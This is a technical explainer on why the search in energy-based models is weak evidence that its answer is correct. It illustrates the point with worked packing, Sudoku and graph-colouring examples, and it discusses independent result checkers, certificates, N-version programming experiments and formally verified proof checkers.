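# Checking the outputs of energy-based models directly, without trusting the search that found them

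## How energy-based models reach an answer, and why the search is weak evidence for it

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the energy, to each pairing of an input with a candidate answer. Lower energy means a better fit. In Sudoku, the input is the printed grid with its clues, and the candidates are completed grids. Because the model only scores candidates, a separate procedure, the search, has to produce the answer. It starts from a candidate, repeatedly changes it to lower the energy, and eventually stops. The output is the candidate it stops on, after any rounding.

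Write x for the input and y for a candidate. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial on the field, define the prediction as

ŷ = argmin_y E(x, y),

that is, the candidate y with the lowest energy for the given x. Many of these models also have a probabilistic reading, in which the probability of y given x is proportional to exp(−E(x, y)). Actual probabilities would require a sum over every possible y, which is usually out of reach. Prediction can do without the sum, because it is the same for all candidates that answer one input.

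The formula takes the minimum over all candidates, but a search visits only a few of them. An empty Sudoku grid has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, so there are about 10⁷⁷ ways to fill it. The ŷ a program reports is the candidate where its search ended, which may not be the one with the lowest energy.

Some energies are formulas that a person wrote from the rules of a problem. Others, called learned energies, are neural networks fitted to examples. With a learned energy, the lowest-energy answer may also be wrong, and even a thorough search cannot rule that out.

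### A three-item example

For example, the task might be to choose the items with the greatest total value that fit in a bag with a weight capacity of 8. Item A has value 10 and weight 5, item B has value 7 and weight 4, and item C has value 6 and weight 3. The energy of a selection is minus its total value, so more valuable selections have lower energy. With three items, there are only eight possible selections.

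| Selection | Weight | Energy | Fits a capacity of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A | 5 | −10 | yes |
| B | 4 | −7 | yes |
| C | 3 | −6 | yes |
| A and B | 9 | −17 | no |
| A and C | 8 | −16 | yes |
| B and C | 7 | −13 | yes |
| A, B and C | 12 | −23 | no |

The capacity is a hard constraint, a written condition that an acceptable output must meet. A selection is feasible if it meets every hard constraint exactly. The best feasible selection is A and C, which fills the bag completely and has energy −16. Two selections have lower energies, but both are too heavy. The energy as written does not depend on weight, so either the search has to keep within the capacity by some other means, or the modeller has to add a penalty term, a part of the energy that raises the total for excess weight without ruling it out.

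Learned models often carry their constraints inside the energy. Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, build the energy of a large puzzle out of many small energies:

E(x, y) = w₁ f(y₁; c₁) + w₂ f(y₂; c₂) + … + w_K f(y_K; c_K).

Each term in the sum scores one local constraint, where y_k is the part of the candidate that constraint k concerns, c_k describes the constraint, and w_k is its weight. In the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for N queens on an N-by-N chessboard with none attacking another, the constraints cover the rows, columns and diagonals. The same small network f scores every constraint, so a model trained on small boards can also score large ones. A low sum suggests that the candidate meets every constraint but does not prove it, because f is a learned approximation of the constraints.

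Discrete choices are hard for any method that moves in small steps, because there is nothing between taking an item and leaving it. The usual remedy is a relaxation, an easier version of the problem that allows more answers. In the packing problem, y_A, y_B and y_C are each 1 if the item is taken and 0 if it is left, and the relaxation also allows every fraction in between. A search might then stop at (1, 0.75, 0), which means all of A and three quarters of B. This weighs 5 + 3 = 8, within the capacity, and has energy −15.25.

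Three quarters of B cannot be packed, so the relaxed answer needs a decoder, a rule that turns it into a discrete output. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives A and B, which together weigh 9 and exceed the capacity, although the relaxed answer did not. Rounding down gives A alone, which is feasible and has energy −10. Roketlishvili and colleagues use similarly simple decoders, such as taking the largest entry in each row of the board. They warn that even the exact lowest point of a relaxed energy can decode to an invalid answer.

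### Gradient descent

For continuous candidates a standard search is gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the energy at the current candidate, and one step moves the candidate a little way against it:

y_{t+1} = y_t − η ∇E(x, y_t),

where the step size η is a small positive number. An energy with a single variable and no input is enough to show what can go wrong:

E(y) = (y² − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)².

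The first term is zero at y = 1 and y = −1, which gives the curve two valleys. The second term tilts the curve slightly and is zero only at y = 1. Both terms are squares, so the energy is never negative. Since E(1) = 0, the lowest point is y = 1.

The slope is E′(y) = 4y(y² − 1) + 0.2(y − 1). The search starts at y = −1.5 with step size η = 0.05. The energy there is 2.19 and the slope is −8, so the first step leads to −1.5 + 0.05 × 8 = −1.1, where the energy is 0.485. The slope is now −1.344, so the second step is shorter and leads to about −1.033, with energy 0.418. The steps keep shrinking as the slope approaches zero, and the search converges to y = −0.947, where the gradient is zero and the energy is about 0.390.

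The slope factors as (y − 1)(4y² + 4y + 0.2), so it is zero at three points. These are the lowest point at y = 1, the bottom of the wrong valley at y = −0.947, and the top of the ridge between them at y = −0.053, where the energy is about 1.105. With small enough steps, every search that starts to the left of the ridge ends in the wrong valley. If the starting point is chosen uniformly at random between −2 and 2, that happens about 49% of the time.

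The failed run, which ends at y = −0.947, looks the same as a run that ends at y = 1, except that its final energy is 0.390 instead of 0. In both runs, the energy falls at every step, the gradient goes to zero, and a small step in either direction from the final y raises the energy. The final energy reveals the error in this example because a sum of squares has a known lower bound of zero. A neural network fitted to data usually has no known lower bound, so a final energy of 0.390 could be the lowest possible or far above it.

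The trap can also occur in higher dimensions. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove that smooth, non-convex local energies can add up to a total with a strict local minimum above the global one, and that gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to the wrong minimum from every start near it. An energy is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, which rules out a second, higher valley. The proof doesn't establish how often trained models have such minima or how often a search falls into them, which are empirical questions.

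### Random sampling

Random sampling gives a search a way out of a valley. In the Metropolis–Hastings method, which Dai and Du present as the general recipe, one step begins at the current candidate y and draws a random proposal y′. If a move from y to y′ is as likely a draw as the reverse, the method moves to y′ with probability

min{1, exp(−(E(y′) − E(y)))}

and otherwise stays at y. Downhill proposals always succeed, and uphill ones succeed some of the time. Suppose the sampler is at −0.947 and draws the proposal −0.5. The energy there is 0.788, a rise of 0.398, so the move succeeds with probability 0.67. A proposal at the very top of the ridge succeeds with probability 0.49.

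A sampler can therefore leave the wrong valley quite easily, but it can also leave the right one. A proposed move from y = 1 to the top of the ridge is accepted with probability 0.33. The theory guarantees that candidates turn up in proportion to exp(−E) over a long run, but this guarantee doesn't cover the single candidate the sampler holds when the run ends. Multiplying the energy by ten makes the sampler gather much more tightly around the lowest point in the long run. However, a proposed move from y = −0.947 to the ridge is then accepted with probability 0.0008, so in a short run the sampler is almost as stuck in its valley as gradient descent.

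Langevin dynamics combines the two ideas. It takes the gradient step and adds random noise,

y_{t+1} = y_t − η ∇E(y_t) + √(2η) ξ_t,

where ξ_t is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. With a finite step size the samples no longer follow the intended distribution exactly. A Metropolis–Hastings correction repairs this, but Dai and Du note that many methods for training energy-based models skip it and run for a fixed number of steps. A run of that sort ends because the count has run out, which has no bearing on whether its last candidate is any good.

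The packing problem has a wrong valley too. A search that adds or removes one item at a time and never exceeds the capacity may pick up B and then C, for a value of 13 at a weight of 7. Item A no longer fits, and dropping either item raises the energy, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at −13 and misses the −16 of A and C. To reach A and C, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler would first have to drop B, which raises the energy from −13 to −6, and it accepts such a proposal about once in 1,100 tries.

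### Wrong fixed points in trained models

These examples are constructed, and a trained model might in principle have a landscape where the search goes wrong less often. The best-documented evidence that trained models also stop in wrong places comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a close relative of energy-based models. HRM applies the same network repeatedly to an internal state z, by the rule z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x), and reads an answer off the final state. It has no explicit energy. Its counterpart to the bottom of a valley is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Gradient descent on an energy also has this form, and its fixed points are exactly the points where the gradient is zero.

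Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's internal state on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles of which the model solves 55.0%. They sorted the runs into four patterns. In the first, the state reaches the solution within a few updates. In the second, it stays in one region for many updates and then jumps to the solution. In the third, it wanders or oscillates without settling. In the fourth, it converges to a fixed point, as it does in a successful run, but the resulting grid is wrong.

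For one puzzle that the model did eventually solve, Ren and Liu restarted it from many states on a plane through both the wrong fixed point and the right one. A clear boundary divided the plane. States nearer the right fixed point reached it in one or two updates, while those nearer the wrong one stayed there for many updates or for good. Ren and Liu also measured how badly each grid broke the rules by counting the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. On the straight line from there to the right fixed point, the count rose slightly and then dropped to zero, much like the double-well curve above. Ren and Liu call it premature to say that HRM really minimises such a quantity, and the plane is only a two-dimensional slice of a high-dimensional space.

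Renaming the digits of a Sudoku, so that every 1 becomes a 4 and so on, does not change the puzzle in any way that matters. Yet when Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine renamed copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that halted by themselves, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. The answer a single run settled on evidently depended in part on how the digits were named. Adding votes across ten saved versions of the model and mixing easier puzzles into the training data raised accuracy to 96.9%.

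HRM also failed in the opposite way on nearly finished puzzles, with only a row or a single cell left to fill. It often found the correct grid early and then moved away from it. It stayed on the correct grid in only about 75% of these puzzles until the change in training data fixed this. So in the original model, an unsettled state did not reliably indicate a wrong answer either.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that decode to incorrect solutions "spurious fixed points". The design of the model in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) guarantees a fixed point for any parameter values, but training determines which fixed point a run reaches, so proving that one exists does not prove that the search will settle on the right answer.

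Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) cite the HRM study in *Energy-Based Reasoners* to caution that convergence alone does not imply correctness. Their own model does have an explicit learned energy, which scores an internal state. The search changes that state by noisy gradient steps to lower the energy, and a simple readout turns the final state into an answer. A run can stop once the gradient falls below a threshold. To make this convergence a useful signal of correctness, they added a training term that encourages it when the answer is right and discourages it when the answer is wrong.

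The training appears to work. On Sudoku-Extreme, correct runs end with small gradients and low energies, while incorrect runs tend to keep moving. The model solves 99.4% of the puzzles in a single run, and 99.9% when it keeps the lowest-energy result of five. For a model trained this way, on puzzles like those it learned from, stopping is decent statistical evidence of a correct answer, but it is still weak support for any particular grid. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, so an error rate of 0.1% leaves roughly 420 wrong grids. Chen and colleagues also state that small gradients do not guarantee correctness, because a run may settle at a spurious minimum.

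Yet anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku could find every one of those wrong grids without looking at a gradient, by comparing each grid with the printed clues and checking its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The comparison is necessary because, as Ren and Liu point out, nothing in HRM's architecture forces it to preserve the given digits, so a grid could have no conflicts and still solve a different puzzle.

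### Judging the output instead of its history

The idea of testing a result without trusting the program that produced it is much older than energy-based models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989; journal version 1995) made result checking a subject of its own in computer science. It dealt mainly with ordinary programs, which return only an answer.

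A certifying algorithm returns both an output y for an input x and a certificate w, which is extra data showing why y is correct. A checker, a separate and usually much simpler program, reads x, y and w and either accepts or rejects. A rejection may mean that the output is wrong or only that the certificate is, and the user discards the result in both cases. McConnell and colleagues also require that the user be able to understand why a valid certificate proves that y is correct. Otherwise, even if the checker is short, the user has to trust it in place of the original algorithm.

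Their first concern was software bugs. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the approach for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after a bug turned up in its module for testing whether a network can be drawn on a page without crossing lines. But McConnell and colleagues stress that certificates also protect against incorrect algorithms, which is the protection needed for an energy search. A descent can end at −0.947 even when its code has no bugs, because the method doesn't guarantee that it will reach y = 1.

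Their introductory example can be restated in terms of energies. The task is to colour the points of a network red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Let the energy of a colouring be the number of lines whose ends have the same colour, and let a search recolour one point at a time, keeping a change only when the energy falls. On a ring of six points, the search can stop at red, green, red, red, green, red. The energy is 2 and no single change lowers it, though alternating the colours would bring it to 0. On a ring of five points, it can stop at red, green, red, green, red, with energy 1. Both searches stopped because no single change would lower the energy, even though a valid colouring exists for the ring of six and none exists for the ring of five.

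A certificate shows which of the two cases holds. If a valid colouring exists, it is its own certificate, and a checker only has to look at each line once. If none exists, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, called an odd cycle, proves it. Colours have to alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need the opposite colour to its own. The checker confirms that the lines belong to the network, form a closed loop, and are odd in number. For the ring of five, this shows that every colouring has an energy of at least 1, so the search had found a best one. The user only has to see that this odd cycle rules out a valid colouring, and does not need to know the theorem that every network without a valid colouring contains an odd cycle.

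For the packing problem, confirming that A and C are feasible takes one addition, 5 + 3 = 8. The claim that no feasible selection has an energy below −16 is harder to check, like the claim that a network has no valid colouring. With three items, we can check it by listing all eight selections. With fifty items, the list would have more than 10¹⁵ rows, so a practical proof has to take another form, such as a bound on the energy any feasible selection could reach.

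Such assurances are already a selling point. In January 2026 Logical Intelligence, which develops energy-based systems, announced pilot programmes for a model named Kona 1.0 and claimed that its systems find solutions within the permitted boundaries, for industries that require certification and auditability before deployment. On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, the company also claims that the model "replaces trust with proof" and makes audit possible. These are the company's claims about its own product, and neither text describes a certificate that would let an outsider confirm a single Kona output.

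## Stating the claim to be checked and building an independent checker

An output can be right in several senses, and each requires different evidence. Suppose a search on the packing problem returns B and C with a reported energy of −13. The table lists six claims an auditor might test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | For B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The reported energy is right | A fresh calculation of the energy from the output | True: −7 − 6 = −13 |
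| Every hard constraint holds | A test of the output against each constraint | True: 4 + 3 = 7, within 8 |
| No small change improves the output | A definition of "small change" and a test that covers all of them | True, if a change adds or removes one item |
| The output is within a stated gap of the best | A lower bound on the energy of every feasible selection | True for a gap of 3 |
| The output is the best | A lower bound equal to the output's own energy | False: A and C has energy −16 |
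| The output serves the real purpose | Knowledge of what the bag is for | Unknown |

No item is worth more than twice its weight, so a selection that weighs at most 8 is worth at most 16, and no feasible selection has an energy below −16. The output's energy is 3 above this lower bound. The energy of selecting A and C equals the bound, which proves that it is the best selection.

The order is only rough, because a later claim doesn't always include the earlier ones. For example, item A alone has energy −10, which is within 6 of the best, but adding C would improve it. The third claim also depends on what counts as a small change. If exchanging one item for another counts, the selection of B and C fails, because exchanging B for A gives the best selection. In Sudoku, checking the second claim is enough, because any grid that agrees with the clues and the rules is a solution.

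*VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) divides the evidence for optimality in the same way for integer linear programming, which optimises whole-number quantities under linear constraints. Substituting a solution into the constraints and the objective shows that its objective value is attainable. Showing that no better solution exists takes a mathematical argument, which a certificate can supply.

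The last claim can't be checked mathematically, because every calculation above takes the values 10, 7 and 6 as given. Suppose A is a tent, B a sleeping bag and C a stove, and somebody guessed their values before a winter trip. The hiker may need the sleeping bag whatever its assigned value, and then the provably best selection is the wrong one. We can judge whether the values are right only by asking people who know the purpose or by seeing how the outputs work in use.

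### Separating rules from preferences

To test the second claim, the checker needs a list of hard constraints. Deriving that list from the energy alone is unsafe, because the search may enforce some rules outside the energy. The packing energy, for example, ignores weight, so a checker built only from it would accept all three items. An energy may also combine rules and preferences in one total.

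Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, give the two kinds of term separate places in the formula. Their system collects 32 candidate answers from four language models and selects the one with the lowest value of

E(x, y) = μ(x, y) + λ C(x, y).

The quality term μ is the average energy from five learned scorers, trained to give correct answers lower energies than incorrect ones. The constraint term C is a sum of penalties that ordinary code computes from the answer. Each penalty is zero when its constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. λ sets the weight of C relative to μ.

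One of their tests is TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning requests, for which they set λ to 2. The budget penalty is the overspend as a fraction of the budget. For a trip with a budget of $2,500, a plan that costs $3,200 gets a penalty of 700/2,500 = 0.28, and one that costs $2,380 gets zero. The other four penalties are the shares of intercity journeys with no valid transport, required entries that are missing, user preferences that the plan ignores, and places that it repeats.

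Code can compute all five penalties exactly, but some may be preferences rather than rules. A plan that relies on a nonexistent flight is useless, but many travellers would accept eating at the same restaurant twice. A request for Chinese food may be a preference that the traveller would give up for a better hotel, while a request for food without nuts may be a rule. Before the check, someone has to decide for each term whether a breach would make an otherwise excellent output unacceptable. If it would, the checker should test the condition as an unweighted yes-or-no question. When a learned term stands in for a rule, like the small network that scores rows and columns in the N-Queens model of Roketlishvili and colleagues, the checker has to test the rule itself instead.

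The results show why a low total energy cannot replace this test. Plans chosen by the combined energy averaged 0.046 on a violation score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 for quality alone and 0.038 for the penalties alone. Adding the quality term to the penalties therefore led to slightly more violations. That may be acceptable if people would like the plans better, but only 14 of the 50 chosen plans had no violations at all. The candidates included at least one plan without violations for 21 of the 50 requests, so in seven cases the system chose a flawed plan when a flawless one was available. Either a better quality score outweighed the penalties, or the energy did not penalise the flaw, since it covers only five of the violation score's eight components.

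Other terms in an energy sum can outweigh even an exact penalty. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Manchingal and colleagues tested their consistency check on 34,120 candidates and found that the penalty was zero exactly when the answer was correct. Every test puzzle had a correct answer among its candidates, but the combined energy selected one in only 699 of 700 puzzles. Discarding all candidates with a nonzero penalty before ranking the rest would have solved the last puzzle too.

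The system runs a separate test after the first selection. It accepts a plan only if the penalties are exactly zero and the five scorers roughly agree. Otherwise it requests more candidates, or abstains if the scorers disagree strongly. After the second round, however, it checks only the scorers' disagreement before returning the plan with the lowest combined energy, so it can still return a plan that exceeds the budget.

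This approach works only where someone can write down the rules, and Manchingal and colleagues list having to do this for every new task as a limitation. Another of their benchmarks includes murder mysteries told as stories, for which they have no penalties to compute and rely on learned quality alone. A checker can recompute that energy, but it has no written rules to test the answer against.

### What independence requires

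In the travel planner, the code that ranks plans by their penalties also decides whether the penalties are zero. If it reads hotel prices from the wrong column, both the ranking and the test will be wrong. An independent checker works from the original problem statement and the final output, and it shares no constraint code, data loading or decoder with the search.

The packing problem shows what can go wrong when the search and the checker share the other two. Suppose the program that loads the data misreads the capacity of 8 as 9. The search then returns A and B, which weigh 9, and a checker that uses the same loader accepts them. Or suppose the search stops at the relaxed answer with all of A and three quarters of B, and the decoder rounds it to A and B. A checker that tests the relaxed answer accepts it, although the user receives a selection that is too heavy. The checker therefore has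 to read the list of items after the last step that could alter it.

Many solvers check their own results. SCIP, an open-source optimisation solver, includes a routine that tests the final solution in the original problem and compares the solver's bounds with external reference values. Testing in the original problem is useful because solvers usually simplify a problem before they search, and an error in that step can produce a solution that fits only the simplified version. But the routine calls SCIP's own feasibility check, so a fault in that check could affect both the solution and its validation.

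Szeider goes further and treats the solver as a black box whose numbers may be wrong. A separate program turns those numbers into a certificate, and a checker verifies every step in exact fractions. If the checker accepts, the claimed optimum is correct for the constraints in the certificate, whatever happened inside the solver. But the certificate contains its own copy of those constraints, so the user still has to compare that copy with the original problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a solver that produced valid proofs about a problem other than the one it received.

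### When separately written programs fail together

A separately written checker shares no code with the search, but the people who wrote the two programs may still misunderstand the problem in the same way. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. The method is most useful if the programs fail independently, so that two rarely go wrong on the same input.

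Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

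Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

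About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the task required. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. Several programmers also had to test whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and considered the specification clear.

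Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had cautioned in the original paper that the result came from a single application and might not extend to others. They concluded only that the method's reliability could fall short of what the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method was useless.

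*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same specification with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The circle through all three can be much larger when the points lie almost on a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several AI systems, so changing the language or the supplier did not reliably remove it.

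Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But at least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, because two or more of its members were wrong on the same input.

These experiments show that agreement between two separately written programs is weaker evidence than their individual failure rates suggest. If both programmers misread a rule, the search will produce outputs that break it and the checker will accept them. The experiments do not measure how often a search and its checker share a fault, because their programs all performed the same calculation. Testing a finished answer, as a checker does, is usually easier and leaves fewer places for a mistake.

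### Two faulty Sudoku checkers

A missing rule can be hard to notice, as a nearly finished Sudoku shows. In this one, rows 2 and 4 are blank.

```
1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9
. . . | . . . | . . .
7 8 9 | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6
------+-------+------
. . . | . . . | . . .
5 6 7 | 8 9 1 | 2 3 4
8 9 1 | 2 3 4 | 5 6 7
------+-------+------
3 4 5 | 6 7 8 | 9 1 2
6 7 8 | 9 1 2 | 3 4 5
9 1 2 | 3 4 5 | 6 7 8
```

The only solution has 456789123 in row 2 and 234567891 in row 4. A correct checker tests the 63 clues as well as the rows, columns and 3×3 boxes.

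Suppose one programmer forgets to check the clues. The checker then accepts every valid completed grid, even one that solves a different puzzle. For example, swapping all the 1s and 2s in the solution keeps every row, column and box valid, but the first row now begins 2, 1, 3 where the puzzle prints 1, 2, 3. A search could make this error, because some models, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, can change the clues.

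Another programmer remembers to check the clues but forgets the boxes. This checker accepts the solution with rows 2 and 4 exchanged, because both rows still contain every digit once and each column has the same digits in a different order. But six of the nine boxes are now wrong. The top-left box, for example, reads 123, 234, 789, with two 2s, two 3s, and no 5 or 6.

| Completed grid | Checker without clues | Checker without boxes | Correct checker |
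|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The solution with all 1s and 2s exchanged | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The solution with rows 2 and 4 exchanged | rejects | accepts | rejects |

In this case, running both faulty checkers and requiring both to accept would catch every error, because each tests the rule that the other omits. If both omitted the box rule, the second checker would catch no errors that the first missed. If the energy also lacks a term for the boxes, the grid with exchanged rows has the same energy as the true solution, so the search could return the wrong grid and the checker would accept it.

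All three checkers accept the correct solution, so tests on correct outputs would never expose the faults. The tests have to include wrong outputs, ideally one for each rule that breaks only that rule. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a case in which such a test caught an error. A program took the word VERIFIED in the report of a proof checker, drat-trim, as a sign of success, but drat-trim reports failure as NOT VERIFIED, which contains the same word. A deliberately false proof exposed the mistake when the program accepted it.

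### What remains to be trusted

An independent checker removes the need to trust the search, but the user still relies on the written rules, the input data, the checker and the machine that runs it. Errors in the rules can be subtle. In the missile specification, Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity about which of two related angles a program should compare. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does under the specification's limited-precision comparison. Translating rules into formal logic can expose such problems. Szeider notes that other researchers found ambiguities in the specification of the certificate format used in his paper when they translated it this way.

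Even a carefully built checker cannot correct errors in its input data. If someone copies a Sudoku clue wrongly, the checker will approve a solution to the wrong puzzle. Comparing the data the checker reads with the original source can catch such errors.

The checker should be small enough for a person to read in full. A Sudoku checker needs to do little more than compare the solution with the clues and apply one test to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Checkers for long mathematical proofs are more complicated, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found defects in three of them, including drat-trim, that undermine the guarantee that whatever they accept is true.

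For such checkers, formal verification offers stronger assurance. It involves writing a mathematical proof that the program accepts only what its specification allows, then having a computer check that proof. One example is cake_lpr, which checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* explains that cake_lpr's correctness proof extends down to the machine code, so the user does not have to trust the compiler that produced it. The processor and memory can still fail, but running the checker again on a different computer would catch some of those failures.

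In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a verified checker matched the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread and beat it on eight, so verification need not make a checker slow. The researchers also planted defects to see whether bad results could get through. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rest of the process let defects through in six places, which the researchers then fixed. A program that calls a checker can also mistake a failed check for a success. According to *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, cake_lpr ends with the exit code that normally signals success even when a proof fails, so the calling program has to look for the exact line that reports a verified result.

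A proof of correctness also shows only that a checker meets its specification. If the specification for a Sudoku checker omits the rule for boxes, a formally verified version will always accept the grid with the exchanged rows.

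## Recomputing the final energy and deciding what its value shows

The simplest check on an output is to calculate its energy again. The checker takes the original input and the output as the user receives it, evaluates each term of the energy separately, and adds the terms up. It compares the total with the value the search reported and keeps the list of terms, because the total can be low even when one term is high. For a hand-written energy, the checker needs only the formula. For a learned energy, it also needs the trained weights, which it must share with the search, although it can load and evaluate them with its own code.

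One learned energy that is simple enough to recompute this way is CRAM, short for Compact Reasoning Associative Memory. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, give a completed Sudoku grid y the energy

E(y) = Σ_{i<j} K_ij(y_i, y_j) + Σ_i B_i(y_i),

where y_i is the digit in cell i, K_ij(a, b) is a learned cost for having digit a in cell i and digit b in cell j, and B_i(a) is a learned cost for having digit a in cell i. The 81 cells form 3,240 pairs, so the energy of a grid has 3,240 + 81 = 3,321 terms. The checker looks each one up in a table of learned numbers.

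### What a fresh calculation exposes

The reported energy may be wrong. Fast searches usually keep running values and adjust them for whatever each move changed, rather than recomputing the whole energy, so a bug or accumulated rounding can make the running value differ from the true one. In the packing problem, replacing B with A in the selection of B and C should take the energy from −13 to −16. If the code subtracts the value of A but doesn't add back the value of B, the reported energy will be −23. CRAM's Sudoku search also uses running values and recomputes them exactly every 4,096 moves.

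A mismatch can also come from the decoder. The relaxed answer to the packing problem has energy −15.25. The recomputed energy is −17 if the decoder rounds that answer to A and B, and −10 if it rounds down to A alone. The answer with energy −17 is worse despite its lower energy, because A and B together exceed the capacity. A checker should therefore investigate any mismatch larger than floating-point rounding error, even when the recomputed energy is lower.

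For some energies a gap between the relaxed and decoded values is built in. When CRAM's cells hold probabilities instead of digits, its energy has an extra term,

(1/β) Σ_i Σ_a p_ia log p_ia,

where p_ia is the probability of digit a in cell i and β is a positive constant. A cell that has settled on one digit adds nothing. A cell that is evenly split among all nine adds −(log 9)/β, or about −2.2/β. An undecided board can therefore have a lower energy than any completed grid, and its value can't stand in for that of the grid it decodes to.

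The final energy is harder to recompute for the Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) of Chen and colleagues, because its energy function scores an internal state instead of the grid. Many states can decode to the same grid and have different energies, so nobody can recompute the reported value from the grid alone. A developer who wants this check has to save the final state with the output. The checker can then confirm that the state has the reported energy and decodes to the grid the user received.

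Finally, the total may be right even though the output breaks a rule. Suppose a Sudoku energy is the sum of 27 learned terms, one for each row, column and box. On the correct solutions in the training data, each term is about 0.1, so the total is about 2.7. On a new puzzle, the search returns a grid with 25 terms at 0.05 and two at 0.6. The total is 25 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.45, lower than for a typical correct solution, but the two high terms are for columns that contain a digit twice. Swapping two neighbouring digits in the same row and box of a correct solution is enough to break two columns this way, because the row and the box still contain every digit once.

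Results from Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, show how small the broken part of a wrong output can be. One of their tasks is 3-SAT, where the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "variable 4 is true" or "variable 9 is false", and holds if at least one of them is met. Oarga and Du trained an energy on single clauses and added up one copy for each clause in the problem. On 100 problems with 50 variables and 218 clauses each, the outputs satisfied 99.63% of the clauses on average, but only 43 outputs satisfied all of them. The other 57 broke an average of about 1.4 clauses each.

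In the examples that Oarga and Du plot, the separate terms show where the fault is. Unsatisfied clauses have higher energy than satisfied ones, and in a graph colouring, lines that join two points of the same colour have higher energy than the other lines. Hoover and colleagues' CRAM also checks terms separately in graph colouring, stopping the search at the first colouring on which no term exceeds its highest value on the training colourings. The same test would reject the Sudoku grid with the total of 2.45, because two of its terms are far above 0.1. On 192 test graphs with ten points each, single runs of CRAM left an average of 0.3 conflicting lines in the whole set.

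Separate terms are useful only if each one belongs to an identifiable rule. EBR's energy is also a sum, with one term per cell, but the network computes every term from the whole board, so a high term for one cell may come from a fault in another.

### Energies with a known floor

If the recomputed value matches the reported one, it still has to be interpreted, which is easiest when the formula gives the energy a known lowest possible value. Dai and Du illustrate this with an idealised energy for a single rule, which is 0 if a candidate meets the rule and a large number C if it does not. The sum of several such energies is 0 if the candidate meets all the rules and at least C otherwise. A recomputed sum of 0 therefore proves that the output meets every rule, however the search found it.

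Hoover and colleagues also set CRAM's weights by hand in this way. Each pair of equal digits in the same row, column or box adds 1 to the energy, and nothing else adds to it, so the energy is the number of conflicting pairs. With these weights, the search solved every Sudoku in their test set.

A value above the floor proves that the output breaks a rule, but a better output may not exist. For example, every colouring of the ring of five points has a conflict.

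The position of the floor depends on how the formula combines the rules. For candidates that must meet rule A or rule B, Dai and Du use

E(y) = −log(exp(−E_A(y)) + exp(−E_B(y))).

If C is large, a candidate that meets only one of the rules has an energy of almost exactly 0. A candidate that meets both has an energy of −log 2, or about −0.69. A checker that accepted only an energy of exactly 0 would therefore reject a candidate that meets both rules.

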